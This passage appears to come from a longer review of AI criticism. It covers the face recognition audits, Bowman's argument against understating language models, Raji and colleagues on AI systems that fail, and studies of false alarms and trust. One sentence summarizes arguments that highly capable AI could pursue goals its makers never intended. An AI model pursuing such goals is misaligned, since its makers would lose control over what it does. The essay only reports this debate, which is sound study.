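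So the critics had been broadly right about face recognition, though they had relied on evidence about something else. Direct evidence now supported the claim that recognition software often makes more false matches for some groups, but it contradicted the stronger claim that all such software is biased. Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues could find no difference between groups in false positives for database-search software from a few developers. One of these programs, from NEC, was by many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested.

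The dispute about Rekognition itself remained unresolved. NIST tested software that developers had submitted, and Amazon had said in January that Rekognition depended too heavily on Amazon's servers for anyone to download it and test it elsewhere. Amazon's report of zero false matches at 99% and the ACLU's report of 28 at 80% could both be correct, since they used different settings and different photos.

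People who accepted NIST's data still disagreed about what it meant. The main lesson for the Security Industry Association (2020), a trade body, was that the technology worked "far more effectively" across racial groups than the press had suggested. One could defend that view by citing the best algorithms, but many others had large gaps. Because algorithms varied so much, Grother and colleagues had refused to average across them, comparing it to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. A customer normally buys one algorithm and needs to know how that one performs.

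### Why the companies stopped selling to police

Lawmakers heard about the audits before NIST published. In May 2019, Buolamwini (2019) testified at the House committee hearing *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* that error rates in the first audit had reached 47% for women with some of the darkest skin types, on a task where guessing would be wrong half the time. She asked Congress to halt police adoption of face recognition until it had set rules.

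Buolamwini supported the request with error rates, but also argued in the testimony that governments and others could abuse face-based tools "regardless of accuracy", an objection a company can't answer by lowering its error rates.

The companies acted within days of one another in June 2020. IBM announced that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) quotes IBM's letter to Congress, in which the company condemned the technology's use for mass surveillance, racial profiling and human rights violations. Two days after IBM's announcement, Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had no plans to sell the technology to police until there was a national law, according to a news report excerpted by the Business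 & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Microsoft had improved its results on the auditors' test, but it still held back from the police market, as did Amazon, which had done far worse on that test. The test measured a different task from recognition, so worries about recognition errors can't be ruled out as a reason, but other pressures were clearly at work.

The most obvious was the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on May 25, which set off protests across the country. Pisani (2020), in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*, notes that Amazon gave no reason for its timing but that the protests had drawn attention to how police use technology to track people. Democrats in Congress had also proposed a police reform bill that would have limited federal use of face recognition and banned it on body cameras. In its short statement, Amazon said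 it hoped the pause would give Congress time to write rules, but didn't mention accuracy or the audits.

The ACLU had already led a coalition against Amazon's police sales for two years (ACLU, 2020). Before the ACLU's test in July 2018, employees, shareholders, nearly 70 civil rights groups and more than 150,000 members of the public had asked Amazon to stop supplying face surveillance to the government. Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits the halt to pressure from these groups and from investors, and calls the audits instrumental in exposing the bias. The protests best explain why the companies acted that week, while the audits and the campaign help to explain why face recognition was one of the things they gave up.

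This complicates Bowman's account, in which critics get harms fixed by keeping the operator's trust. IBM fits that account fairly well, because it worked with the auditors and improved its product. Amazon had called the same researchers' work misleading and never publicly accepted their findings, but it still stopped selling to police under pressure from protesters, campaigners and lawmakers. Researchers whom an operator doesn't trust can sometimes get results through other people who have power over the operator. They still need credibility, but with lawmakers and the public, who may be less likely than Amazon's engineers to notice when someone confuses two tasks.

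Thorbecke (2020) reports in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that some advocacy groups dismissed the one-year pause as a "public relations stunt". In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause indefinitely. The ACLU of Washington (2021) welcomed the decision and said that police use of the technology had already led to the false arrest of several Black men.

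## 2021 and 2022: Bowman's argument and the objections to it

Outside pressure ended Amazon's sales to police in 2020, but Bowman's paper deals with cases where researchers have to persuade the operator directly. It first circulated in October 2021 as a draft titled *When Combating Hype, Proceed with Caution*.

### Why an operator might stop listening

Bowman starts from the premise that researchers in language technology have a duty to tell the people who deploy it how to avoid its harms, and to put pressure on them if telling them isn't enough. The harm he has most in mind is bias by race and gender. He thinks nobody has a reliable way to remove it, and he sees no reason to expect larger models to fix it. Even a system that scored very well on fairness might not be acceptable, because definitions of fairness can conflict and people sometimes defer to a machine more than they would to a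 person making the same decision.

A researcher who worries about such harms may be tempted to stress what models get wrong, in the hope that operators will hold back. Bowman calls this strategic underclaiming when it goes too far. He thinks that stressing real limits carefully could prevent some harm, but he warns against doing it sloppily. He describes the danger in only three sentences of the draft, saying that an operator who has seen a system work will distrust researchers who say that it "does not understand language", and will then ignore their accurate reports of harm.

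The draft offers much more support for some parts of this argument than for others.

| Premise | Support in the draft |
|---|---|
| Researchers sometimes understate what models can do | Case studies of misleading citations |
| Most language models in use show serious bias | Citations to four papers |
| Operators deploy them in important settings anyway | Citations to three examples, including hate speech detection at Facebook |
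| The operator may benefit while others bear the harm | None |
| The operator can see that the system works for its purposes | None (Bowman assumes it, in an "if" clause) |
| An operator who hears a false capability claim will discount a true harm claim | None |

The fourth premise hardly needs a citation, since the recruiter saves a day's reading and it is the applicant who misses out on the job. The last two do need evidence, because they are claims about how organizations behave. One of the three deployment examples is also an odd choice, because it is a Reuters report on a biased recruiting tool that Amazon, according to the headline, had scrapped.

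Bowman also switches between two versions of the last premise. In the three sentences about operators, only the people who made the false claim lose trust. Elsewhere he worries about "our credibility", meaning the whole field's standing with funders, reporters and companies. In that version, operators could dismiss a careful auditor because of a stranger's careless citation. This would make underclaiming a much bigger problem, but only if operators treat researchers as a single group, and the draft gives no evidence that they do.

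If the harm falls on other people, the operator also has a reason to ignore a report of it even when they trust its author completely. An ignored report could therefore result from either indifference or distrust. Telling the two apart would require comparing operators who had first heard an exaggerated criticism with similar operators who hadn't.

Underclaiming could also leave harms unfixed even if no trust is lost. Some harms, such as more effective mass surveillance, arise only when the technology works well. Researchers who believe their field's pessimism may not look for those harms, or may look too late. Bowman mentions this "loss of insight" alongside the loss of credibility but says less about it, although the argument requires no assumptions about what operators think.

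His second concern is that researchers who underrate today's models will struggle to foresee dangerous abilities in future systems or to persuade others to prepare for them. The draft summarizes arguments that highly capable AI could make a few organizations almost unaccountable, or could pursue goals its makers never intended. Bowman adds that if those arguments are wrong, it would be valuable for language researchers to correct them.

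### From the draft to the published paper

Bowman posted the draft online and asked for criticism before submitting it to ACL, a leading conference on language technology. He said he wanted it to introduce researchers in the field to worries about the risks of advanced AI. Most of those he had met at conferences, he said, didn't know about these worries or didn't connect them with their own work. By his own account, the argument took a slightly odd route because he wanted to link the worries to debates the field was already having. That may be why the draft has only three sentences on how operators lose trust but a whole section on long-term risk.

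In the draft's abstract, Bowman wrote that underclaiming "limits our ability to mitigate short-term harms", but he didn't explain how. One reader warned that this might seem like a non sequitur to anyone who had read only the abstract and introduction. The reader also thought "short-term" was unnecessary and might suggest that Bowman considered the problem unimportant. Bowman answered that he had meant to write "present-day" throughout and had missed an old phrase. He then proposed a new sentence, which said that underclaiming damages researchers' credibility and so makes present-day harms harder to reduce.

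The paper appeared at ACL in Dublin in May 2022 under its new title, *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. In the published abstract, Bowman kept his argument about credibility and gave two examples of present-day harm, biased systems "for content moderation or resume screening". The draft hadn't named these examples, though it had cited Facebook's hate speech detection and Amazon's recruiting tool. The revision made the reasoning much easier to follow but added no evidence that operators behave as Bowman expects.

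### Ordinary incentives and careless citation

Another reader of the draft accepted Bowman's criticisms of particular papers but doubted that the papers had understated earlier work to fight hype. Academics in many fields understate existing work, this reader wrote, even where there is little or no hype to fight. Anyone presenting a new method benefits from making the old ones look bad and from saying that they leave a practical problem unsolved. Researchers also tend not to look closely at the papers they cite. Once a citation becomes conventional, they copy it from one another, sometimes for years after a journal has retracted the paper.

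These motives fit several of Bowman's examples better than his own explanation does. Zhang and colleagues (2020) cited Jia and Liang's misleading-sentence experiment as evidence of a weakness their own method was meant to fix. The reader pointed out that it would be strange to fight hype by saying that language systems can't do something and then announcing a system that can. Jang and Lukasiewicz also described a flaw to offer a remedy. Xu and colleagues (2020) mentioned the same experiment briefly in a broad review of attacks on AI models, and the reader suspected they had copied an out-of-date description.

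Another commenter gave a new example of a weak comparison. The developers of Delphi, a system trained on a very large set of ethical judgments, reported that it scored 91%, while GPT-3 scored 52%, about what guessing would achieve. But GPT-3 had received no examples of the test's unusual format. With a few examples and a better prompt, it scored about 84%, which cut the gap from 39 points to seven. According to the commenter, the abstract left this out.

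Bowman largely agreed. He said an earlier version of the paper had discussed some of these motives, but he cut the discussion, partly for lack of space and partly because he thought researchers were more likely to keep reading criticism of their work if it assumed good intentions. In his defense, he noted that a growing share of the field, possibly most of it, now analyzed models or built datasets, and so had less to gain from a weak comparison. But he conceded that he had been too charitable and had implied implausible motives for some authors.

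The hype explanation has some anecdotal support. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023), Bowman told Chris Potts, one of his PhD advisers at Stanford, that colleagues had treated overstatement as deeply irresponsible and understatement as "excusable or even desirable", and that someone occasionally said so outright. The draft also has a more sympathetic explanation. Good scores on popular tests had so often led to disappointment that researchers had become skeptical of any encouraging result, a skepticism Bowman considered rational.

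Reiter (2026) complains in *NLP Research Culture* that the field still does not prioritize rigor. Researchers use poor datasets when better ones are available, keep obsolete measures because leaderboards require them, run experiments badly and show little interest in whether anyone can reproduce the results. Reiter also lists data contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Contamination makes a model look better than it is, so carelessness can lead to overclaiming too. The incentive to beat a weak rival better explains why errors about existing systems would lean toward pessimism.

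Motive affects which false claims operators are likely to hear, though it makes no difference to an operator who hears one and knows it is false. A weak comparison in a paper about a new method mainly misleads other researchers, some of whom will waste time on problems that newer models have already solved. Bowman said he had not thought of that effect and found the point useful. A platform's moderation staff will probably never see the paper. His argument about harm depends most on strategic underclaiming, which is aimed at operators and the public, but the citation errors he documents are mostly academic. The parrots paper fits his argument better, because it combines warnings about harm with a broad claim about understanding and reached far more people.

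### The missing evidence

One commenter asked whether any empirical work could help estimate the risk or find better ways to reduce it. Bowman called this a "missed opportunity" that he had lacked the time and expertise to pursue. He thought other applied sciences had probably been through something similar, but he knew of no good analogies and suggested searching the history and sociology of science.

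The same commenter questioned Bowman's assumption that the effects of language technology will grow as it improves, suggesting that they might grow simply because it is fashionable and more people deploy it, even where that is a bad idea. Bowman replied that researchers in the field and neighboring fields were already discussing this and that he had little to add. But the point also matters for his argument about trust. An operator who bought a tool because competitors had one may never have checked whether it works, and would then have no firsthand results to compare with a critic's claim.

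### Whether hype does more damage

Nobody in these exchanges defended false claims, but a critic can accept that underclaiming is a fault and still think hype is much worse. Bowman agrees that hype is a serious problem and can encourage operators to deploy systems recklessly. As an example, he cites a 2018 paper that claimed human parity in translation, which later studies found had greatly overstated what the system could do. He replies that reviewers already watch for overclaiming but few watch for underclaiming, and that better tests would reduce both. He doesn't try to measure which fault does more harm.

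Potts pressed him on this in the interview with an example about resume screening. Potts often gets emails from people who want to use AI models for purposes that alarm him, and he described an imaginary but typical email. The sender is using a model trained on movie reviews to make predictions about job applications, and wants help because the software won't run. Potts feels an urge to answer "No way", even though this may understate what AI can do, since some other system would probably work. A blunt answer might prevent real harm, and the sender has already heard plenty of exaggeration elsewhere.

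Bowman answered that he had written for researchers and was thinking much less about what they told the press or the public. He agreed that hype leads to bad ideas such as hasty attempts at resume screening, but he didn't think Potts needed to exaggerate. He called building a screener from such data "an enormous red flag" and said researchers can show rigorously how it will go wrong.

That is a good answer to the email, because the accurate warning is also short. The model was trained on movie reviews, not job applications. The answer is less helpful when a vendor sells a screener that nobody outside the company has tested. A critic then has no rigorous evidence that the product fails, and can honestly say only that the vendor has not shown that it works.

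The answer also exposes a gap in the original argument. If the paper is about how researchers talk to one another, operators aren't part of that conversation, and they would lose trust only if the false claims reached them somehow. Bowman was more specific in the interview. As he spent more time near the companies that build large language models, he saw a risk that people there would stop taking capable academic researchers seriously because the researchers seemed uninterested in real progress. Engineers at those companies are more likely than a hiring manager to read research papers and know when one is out of date. Potts didn't share the worry and said that researchers were being taken very seriously at the time, which was another reason to get things right.

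By the time of the interview, in February 2023, Bowman was on sabbatical from New York University at Anthropic. He had also started a group at the university to study AI alignment, the problem of getting capable systems to do what people want. The draft, which predates the interview by more than a year, lists only his university affiliation. A skeptical reader could still note that companies like Anthropic gain when researchers stop calling their products weak, but the draft's evidence about citations is public, so readers can check it regardless of who employs him.

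### Systems that do not work

A month after Bowman's paper appeared at ACL, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made what looks like the opposite complaint in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. It opens with the claim that "Deployed AI systems often do not work", and they think that scholars and policymakers, including critics of AI, give these systems too much credit. Bowman's draft thanks Deborah Raji, who had also worked on the second face recognition audit, among others, for conversations that helped develop it.

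Raji and colleagues use the term "functionality assumption" for the mistake of taking for granted that a system works and asking only whether it is fair or might be misused. Audits of hiring tools, for example, mostly check whether the impact ratio reaches 0.8 and rarely mention whether anyone has shown that the tool's predictions are valid. Critics can also spread hype themselves, which Raji and colleagues call "criti-hype," a term they take from Lee Vinsel. Their example is disinformation researchers who accept companies' claims that recommendation software can control how people vote.

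"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022) examines what people miss when they assume that AI systems work. From a database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, it selects 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology caused a reported harm, and sorts them by cause.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | No system could do the job with the data available | Software that claims to detect "criminality" from a face |
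| Engineering failure | Developers design, build or test the system badly, or leave out a safeguard | Idaho's formula for disability aid, whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors |
| Failure after deployment | The system meets conditions its developers did not prepare for | A Google search feature that presented advice on what not to do during a seizure as what to do |
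| Communication failure | Someone overstates or misdescribes what the product does | ScaleFactor, whose "AI" accounting was mostly the work of human accountants |

The cases show that such failures happen and take many forms. But Raji and colleagues chose them because the systems had failed, much as examples are chosen for an adversarial test set. The collection therefore can't show how often deployed systems fail, and it gives little support to the "often" in the paper's first sentence.

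The two papers don't conflict when a system actually fails. Michigan's MIDAS software falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud, and one of the people it accused had to file for bankruptcy. It is accurate to say that MIDAS did not work, and Bowman objects only to negative claims that are false or misleading. Raji and colleagues also expect evidence of failure to strengthen a complaint about harm, because failure is often easier to measure than unfairness and existing law already covers defective products. This is broadly consistent with Bowman's prediction that critics will lose trust if they make false claims about what a system can't do, since accurate claims may earn them trust.

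Their cases do weaken his premise that operators can see how well their tools work. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had paid someone else to take their English exam for a UK visa. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of immigration, lacked the expertise to check these results, but it began canceling visas without first getting an outside opinion. New York's transit agency had even less excuse, because it continued its face recognition program after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. A critic who overstated the faults of either system would have run little risk of the operator catching the error from its own results, but might have struggled to make the operator care.

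The papers come closer to disagreeing about what it means for a system to work. Raji and colleagues list moderation tools that regularly flag safe content among products that don't work. The operator of the hypothetical moderation tool described earlier would say it works, and Bowman would call it both useful and harmful. Raji and colleagues grant that expectations of accuracy depend on whom you ask, but telling that operator flatly that the tool doesn't work would invite the distrust Bowman describes.

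In one passage, Raji and colleagues come close to making Bowman's argument. When critics say that no AI could ever do a certain task, they may rely on philosophical or morally contested grounds. Raji and colleagues warn that such arguments can be difficult to use in practice and may need to be backed by evidence of specific failures. The same applies to the claim that a system doesn't understand language.

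Raji and colleagues disagree with Bowman most clearly about the future. They call the fear of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature" and want more attention on products that fail now. Bowman thought the field should start preparing for much more capable systems, and that underclaiming made this harder. A critic can accept everything Raji and colleagues say about Michigan or the Home Office without accepting their forecast, because a badly built benefits formula provides very little evidence of how the best language models will develop.

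### A rule for reporting failures

Bowman's most practical proposal is a rule of thumb for authors and reviewers. He modeled it on the Bender Rule, named after Emily Bender, which asks authors to say which human languages they studied so that readers don't mistake results about English for results about language in general. Under Bowman's rule, anyone who reports that a model failed a test should make clear:

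1. what kind of model failed;
2. whether it is significantly less capable than the best available in its field;
3. whether someone designed the test to trick that model or a similar one.

Authors can leave out the second and third points when they don't apply.

Suppose a researcher wrote in 2020, citing Jia and Liang, that "AI cannot understand what it reads, because one irrelevant sentence is enough to fool it." The sentence leaves out all three points: the models predated modern pretraining, newer ones were well ahead by 2020, and Jia and Liang had designed the test to trick them. A version that follows the rule might read:

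In 2017, researchers tested 16 reading comprehension models that predated modern pretraining. The models scored 75 out of 100 on average, but 36 when the researchers added a misleading sentence chosen to trick each model. Newer models do much better on such questions, though they still lose more points than people do.

This wording keeps the finding and drops the claim about understanding, which the test could not settle. It also makes clear that the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. An operator who had seen a newer model do well could accept all of it.

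One commenter on the draft suggested another way to use old evidence. An author could describe an old failure, explain how developers fixed it, and say what would have limited the damage in the meantime, such as slower deployment or more human review. A new technology with similar early faults might need the same precautions. The lesson would be about deployment rather than what the newest models can do. Bowman said he would add something about when citing older evidence makes sense.

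Bowman deliberately applied the rule only to failures. Developers usually make sure that a new model can still do what the old one could, so a reported success tends to stay true, while a reported failure may soon be out of date. He later helped with a contest that tested a related idea by offering prizes for important tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. He told Potts that it ran for five or six months in 2022 and awarded several third-place prizes, but that no entry met the standard for first place.

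This reasoning works less well for bias. Bowman himself saw no reason to think that larger models would be fairer, so an old finding of bias may still hold for a new model. It may also be out of date, as the Gender Shades result for Microsoft now is. Readers can't infer from the model's age whether the finding still holds, so they need a new test.

A harm claim also needs details that Bowman's rule leaves out. For example, a report that a resume screener failed could meet all three of Bowman's conditions without specifying whether the screener rejected good candidates or favored men. NIST's recommendations for reporting bias in face recognition are more useful here because they also cover who is affected by the errors and what the consequences are.

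## Evidence that false claims cost a source its influence

Bowman predicted that operators would stop listening to researchers who understated what AI could do, but had no study to cite for it. Researchers in other fields have tested similar ideas using tornado warnings, pandemic forecasts and games played for money. Bowman's prediction combines three claims: an error lowers trust in whoever made it, the distrust spreads to other things they say, and decision makers then act differently. There is decent evidence that errors lower trust, and mixed evidence that decision makers act differently as a result. There is hardly any evidence that distrust spreads in the way the prediction requires, with a false statement about what a system can do discrediting a true one about whom it hurts.

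### How an error affects trust

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice when they had already formed a view. People gave the advice less weight than their own opinion. They judged an adviser quickly, and a good reputation was easier to lose than to gain.

Bowman's operator is in much the same position, with an opinion about the tool and results to compare with a critic's claims. The uneven revision supports Bowman, because a critic caught in one false claim may need several accurate ones to regain influence. But people's preference for their own opinion suggests that an operator might also neglect a harm report from a critic who had never been wrong.

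*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) describes five survey experiments from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, in which more than 6,000 American adults read different messages about models of the epidemic. According to Cornell's press release, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), messages that played down the models' uncertainty and emphasized the worst outcomes raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%, mostly among people who knew less about science.

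Other participants read that earlier projections had been reversed. Dolan (2020), in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*, reports that reversals were associated with lower trust in science. Kreps and Kriner write more cautiously in their abstract that reversals "may temper these effects or even reduce scientific trust". On their evidence, exaggeration can work at first, which helps explain why a worried researcher might try it, but it may reduce trust later.

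A reversed projection differs from underclaiming, though. A careful modeler can easily be wrong early in a pandemic, while Bowman had in mind researchers who repeated results that were already out of date, or stretched them. People do seem to notice the difference. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked Americans what a false alarm was. 41% described a reasonable warning about a storm that then changed, and 35% described a warning that nobody should have given. Some in the second group said that forecasters had lied. An operator who catches a critic using a five-year-old result may well see the criticism as the second kind of false alarm.

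### Whether distrust spreads to other claims

Kreps and Kriner's result suggests that a reversal in some models' projections could lower trust in science generally. That would support Bowman's broader worry that careless researchers damage the whole field's standing.

In the web search experiment reported in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, however, false results did not lower people's trust in accurate results on the same page. A banner that warned about the reputation of the sources slightly lowered the average trust rating of accurate results, from 2.72 to 2.47 among roughly 1,200 participants. Google's own banner, which said only that the results were changing quickly, made no difference.

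If people judge critics of AI the way they judge search results, an operator who sees one bad paper won't necessarily distrust the next author. A general warning that the critics are unreliable might do more damage, and Bowman's paper could be quoted as one. Bowman names particular papers, which should limit that risk, but a company that wanted to dismiss an audit could still cite Bowman's paper and leave out the details.

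Neither the two experiments nor the weather studies tested whether a person's error about one subject discredits them on another. A forecaster's record on earlier tornado warnings is direct evidence of how reliable the next one is. A researcher's mistake about reading comprehension is much weaker evidence about their audit of a resume screener, especially if the audit comes with data. People may generalize anyway, but nobody seems to have tested this by comparing operators who had heard an exaggerated criticism with operators who hadn't.

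Surveys can't fill this gap, but they do show how much the public trusts AI scientists to begin with. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of American adults to rate scientists on a five-point scale. Higher scores are more favorable, including on unintended consequences.

| Average rating | AI scientists (2025) | Scientists in general (2025) | Climate scientists (2023) |
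|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Mistakes get caught | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |

People trusted AI scientists much less than other scientists, but thought them nearly as competent and nearly as likely to have their mistakes caught. The gap in trust therefore seems to have more to do with values and side effects than with a record of getting things wrong. Ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025. The survey asked about AI scientists as a group, and many respondents were probably thinking of the people who build AI, so the results don't show how the public regards researchers who criticize AI.

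### False alarms and what people do next

Tornado warnings can help show whether errors make people ignore a source, because about three-quarters of US warnings are false alarms. Trainor and colleagues surveyed households in counties that had just had severe weather and compared what people did with the county's false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed. People in counties with higher ratios were less likely to act. A ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with an estimated reduction of roughly 18% in the odds of taking any protective action, and roughly 39% in the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

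Other factors mattered at least as much. Having no family emergency plan lowered the odds of acting by about as much as a 38-point rise in the false alarm ratio. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result, which they believed was the first direct evidence of its kind.

Their data fit the idea of lost trust rather badly. Most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%, yet 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale. Once the analysis controlled for other factors, the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, but trust in local forecasters did. People who trusted them more thought false alarms were rarer. People in counties with many false alarms may have learned to stay put without consciously judging the forecasters, or those counties may have differed in some way that the survey did not measure.

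Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, looked for the same pattern in four surveys of more than 4,000 people across the southeastern United States and did not find it. The share of warnings that were false in a person's county predicted neither how common they thought false alarms were nor whether they took protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were more likely to take action. But the county average was about 87%, and about 30% of participants lived where every recent warning had been false. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a usually reliable source starts making mistakes, which is closer to the case Bowman feared.

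Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the country and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after controlling for tornado strength and warning time. This evidence is indirect because casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) come closest to testing each step from perceived errors to lost trust to ignored warnings. In their large regional survey, people who thought the National Weather Service made more errors trusted it less, and people who trusted it less said they would be less likely to respond to a future warning. But the survey measured only beliefs and intentions, and people who already distrust the agency may remember more of its errors.

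*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that tested whether false alarms reduce trust in advice. People decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if unsalted roads froze. A computer program advised them, and its false alarm rate varied between groups. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, one group saw 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations to salt, or 68%, and another saw 29 in 45, or 64%. The first group trusted the advice less and followed it less often. The effect was moderate, but LeClerc and Joslyn knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant effect in decisions about weather.

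Cutting false alarms slightly below the usual level made no significant difference, and cutting them a lot led to worse decisions. Telling people the probability of frost, however, improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found out more about why. In their main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds of a game for money. In each round, they either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. The cost was 75 tokens for half of the students. Losses happened about half the time, so these students did best to take the risk unless a forecast indicated that a loss was unusually likely. Some players saw the probability of a loss, some got a flat recommendation, some got both and some got neither.

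Recommendations given without a probability worked well when they told players to do what already made sense, but less well when they told players to abandon their usual choice, because a false alarm did more damage to advice that had sounded certain. Adding the probability kept most of the benefit of both methods. In a follow-up study, explaining how the recommendations were worked out was a poor substitute for giving the probability.

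An auditor who wants an employer to change its screener is also asking it to abandon its usual choice. "This tool cannot judge applicants" is a flat recommendation, and a few good hires will make it look like a false alarm. An error rate for each group is more like a probability. The analogy isn't exact, since the students had no reason to protect the habit they were giving up, but it supports the kind of reporting Bowman and NIST recommended.

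People who distrust a warning may check it rather than ignore it. After repeated false alarms from the evacuation siren in Carnation, Washington, one resident told Nautilus that the next time it sounded, they would wait and try to find out whether the alarm was real. Waiting is dangerous when a flood may be coming, but a platform usually has time to check a report of bias. Distrust might therefore only delay a fix, provided the platform investigates.

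*Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts false alarms about volcanoes with failures to warn. Later reviewers judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean to be justified, although the feared eruption didn't come. Failures to warn before deadly eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. A critic who wrongly says that an AI tool will fail is like a forecaster who raises a false alarm, and a vendor who wrongly says that it is safe is like one who fails to warn. If the public judges AI in the same way, people who hype it should lose more trust than people who understate its abilities, at least once someone gets hurt.

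### Who is speaking, and to whom

In Kreps and Kriner's experiments, the effect of criticizing the models depended heavily on who did it. Support for using models to guide reopening fell by 13% among people who read a quote in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models. Similar criticism from Republicans had little effect, apparently because people expected it, though Dolan reports that it raised support among Democrats.

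If operators react in the same way, a critic known for disliking AI may have little influence on them even before making a mistake, and so would lose little of it by exaggerating. Bowman's warning would apply best to researchers like him, whom the company regards as fair and whose criticism comes as a surprise, because they have the most influence to lose. This is an inference from party politics to company politics.

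Trust also depends on people's existing attitudes. In a large survey, Cologna and colleagues (2025) found lower trust in scientists among men, conservatives, people who favor hierarchy between social groups, and those who think ordinary people's common sense should outrank science. *Conservatives less trusting of science compared to liberals in the United States* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which the political gap appeared across many scientific fields and targeted messages failed to close it. Views of AI scientists are less politically divided so far. Walter and colleagues found a gap between liberals and conservatives of 0.28 points on their five-point scale for AI scientists in 2025, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general. A false claim about AI should therefore be more likely to change people's minds than one about the climate, on which most people already have a firm view.

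It is less clear whether a source can protect itself by admitting uncertainty. Stating the odds helped in the salting and token games, but Kreps and Kriner found that stressing uncertainty could reduce trust in some contexts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) examined 48 experiments and found mixed results. According to Schipani's summary in *Journalism and Public Trust in Science*, disagreement among experts was the only kind of uncertainty that consistently had bad effects. Anyone who publicly corrects a colleague for understating AI's abilities risks those effects, because the correction is itself a disagreement among experts.

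There is less evidence about admitting an error afterward. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open, since openness can reduce skepticism and improve trust in the message and its source. Cologna and colleagues similarly suggest that scientists should become more receptive to feedback, because people rated scientists' openness lower than their integrity. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither shows how much trust a researcher would regain by correcting an error.

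### Companies and regulators

Most of these participants were members of the public or students, but Bowman was worried about organizations. A platform can check a critic's claims against its own records, so trust may matter less to it than to a survey respondent. It also has money at stake, which none of the surveys reproduced.

Officials often can't check the claims they receive, so they depend on someone who can. In *Use of Modeling to Inform Decision Making in North Carolina*, a pandemic interview study, a local government official said their office had not tried to vet the data. It relied on the health director, who gathered models and guidance from state and federal agencies. An interviewee in health care said they used about five models and didn't want to "pick and choose". One bad forecast matters less when it is one of several and the official trusts the person interpreting them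 rather than the forecaster. But a critic could also lose influence over a regulator by losing the confidence of a single technical adviser.

During the pandemic, officials also listened to a forecaster that was badly wrong. In April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, at the University of Washington, projected about 60,000 US deaths in the first wave. Deaths passed that figure before the end of the month and exceeded 125,000 by July 1. According to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*, the model was reportedly influential in the White House even as other modelers called it flawed and too optimistic. The institute revised it several times, and its later projections were close to those of other prominent models. The White House may have listened mainly before the error was obvious, but outside experts had already objected, and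 officials still used the forecast, which was clear, available and more hopeful than its rivals.

### Dreyfus and the chess program

AI also has a case of a critic who underestimated a machine, and the critic's audience was the researchers who built the machines. The case began with an overestimate by the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in a 1957 speech, published the next year with Allen Newell, that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it.

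The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus examined such promises in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. He pointed out that Simon's deadline was two years away, that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that one by Newell, Simon and a colleague had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. His main argument was that people rely on a sense of context and of what matters, which rule-following programs would struggle to reproduce. He therefore expected progress in translation and problem solving to stall after early successes.

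In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a new program written at MIT by Richard Greenblatt and others. A newsletter for AI researchers announced the result with a headline that recalled the ten-year-old who had beaten an earlier program and added that the machine could beat Dreyfus. Many people took his 1965 remark as a prediction that computers would never play decent chess. Dreyfus replied, correctly, that it had described the programs of the time. But the paper's general argument encouraged the broader reading, and readers who had watched Mac Hack win had little reason to give him the benefit of the doubt.

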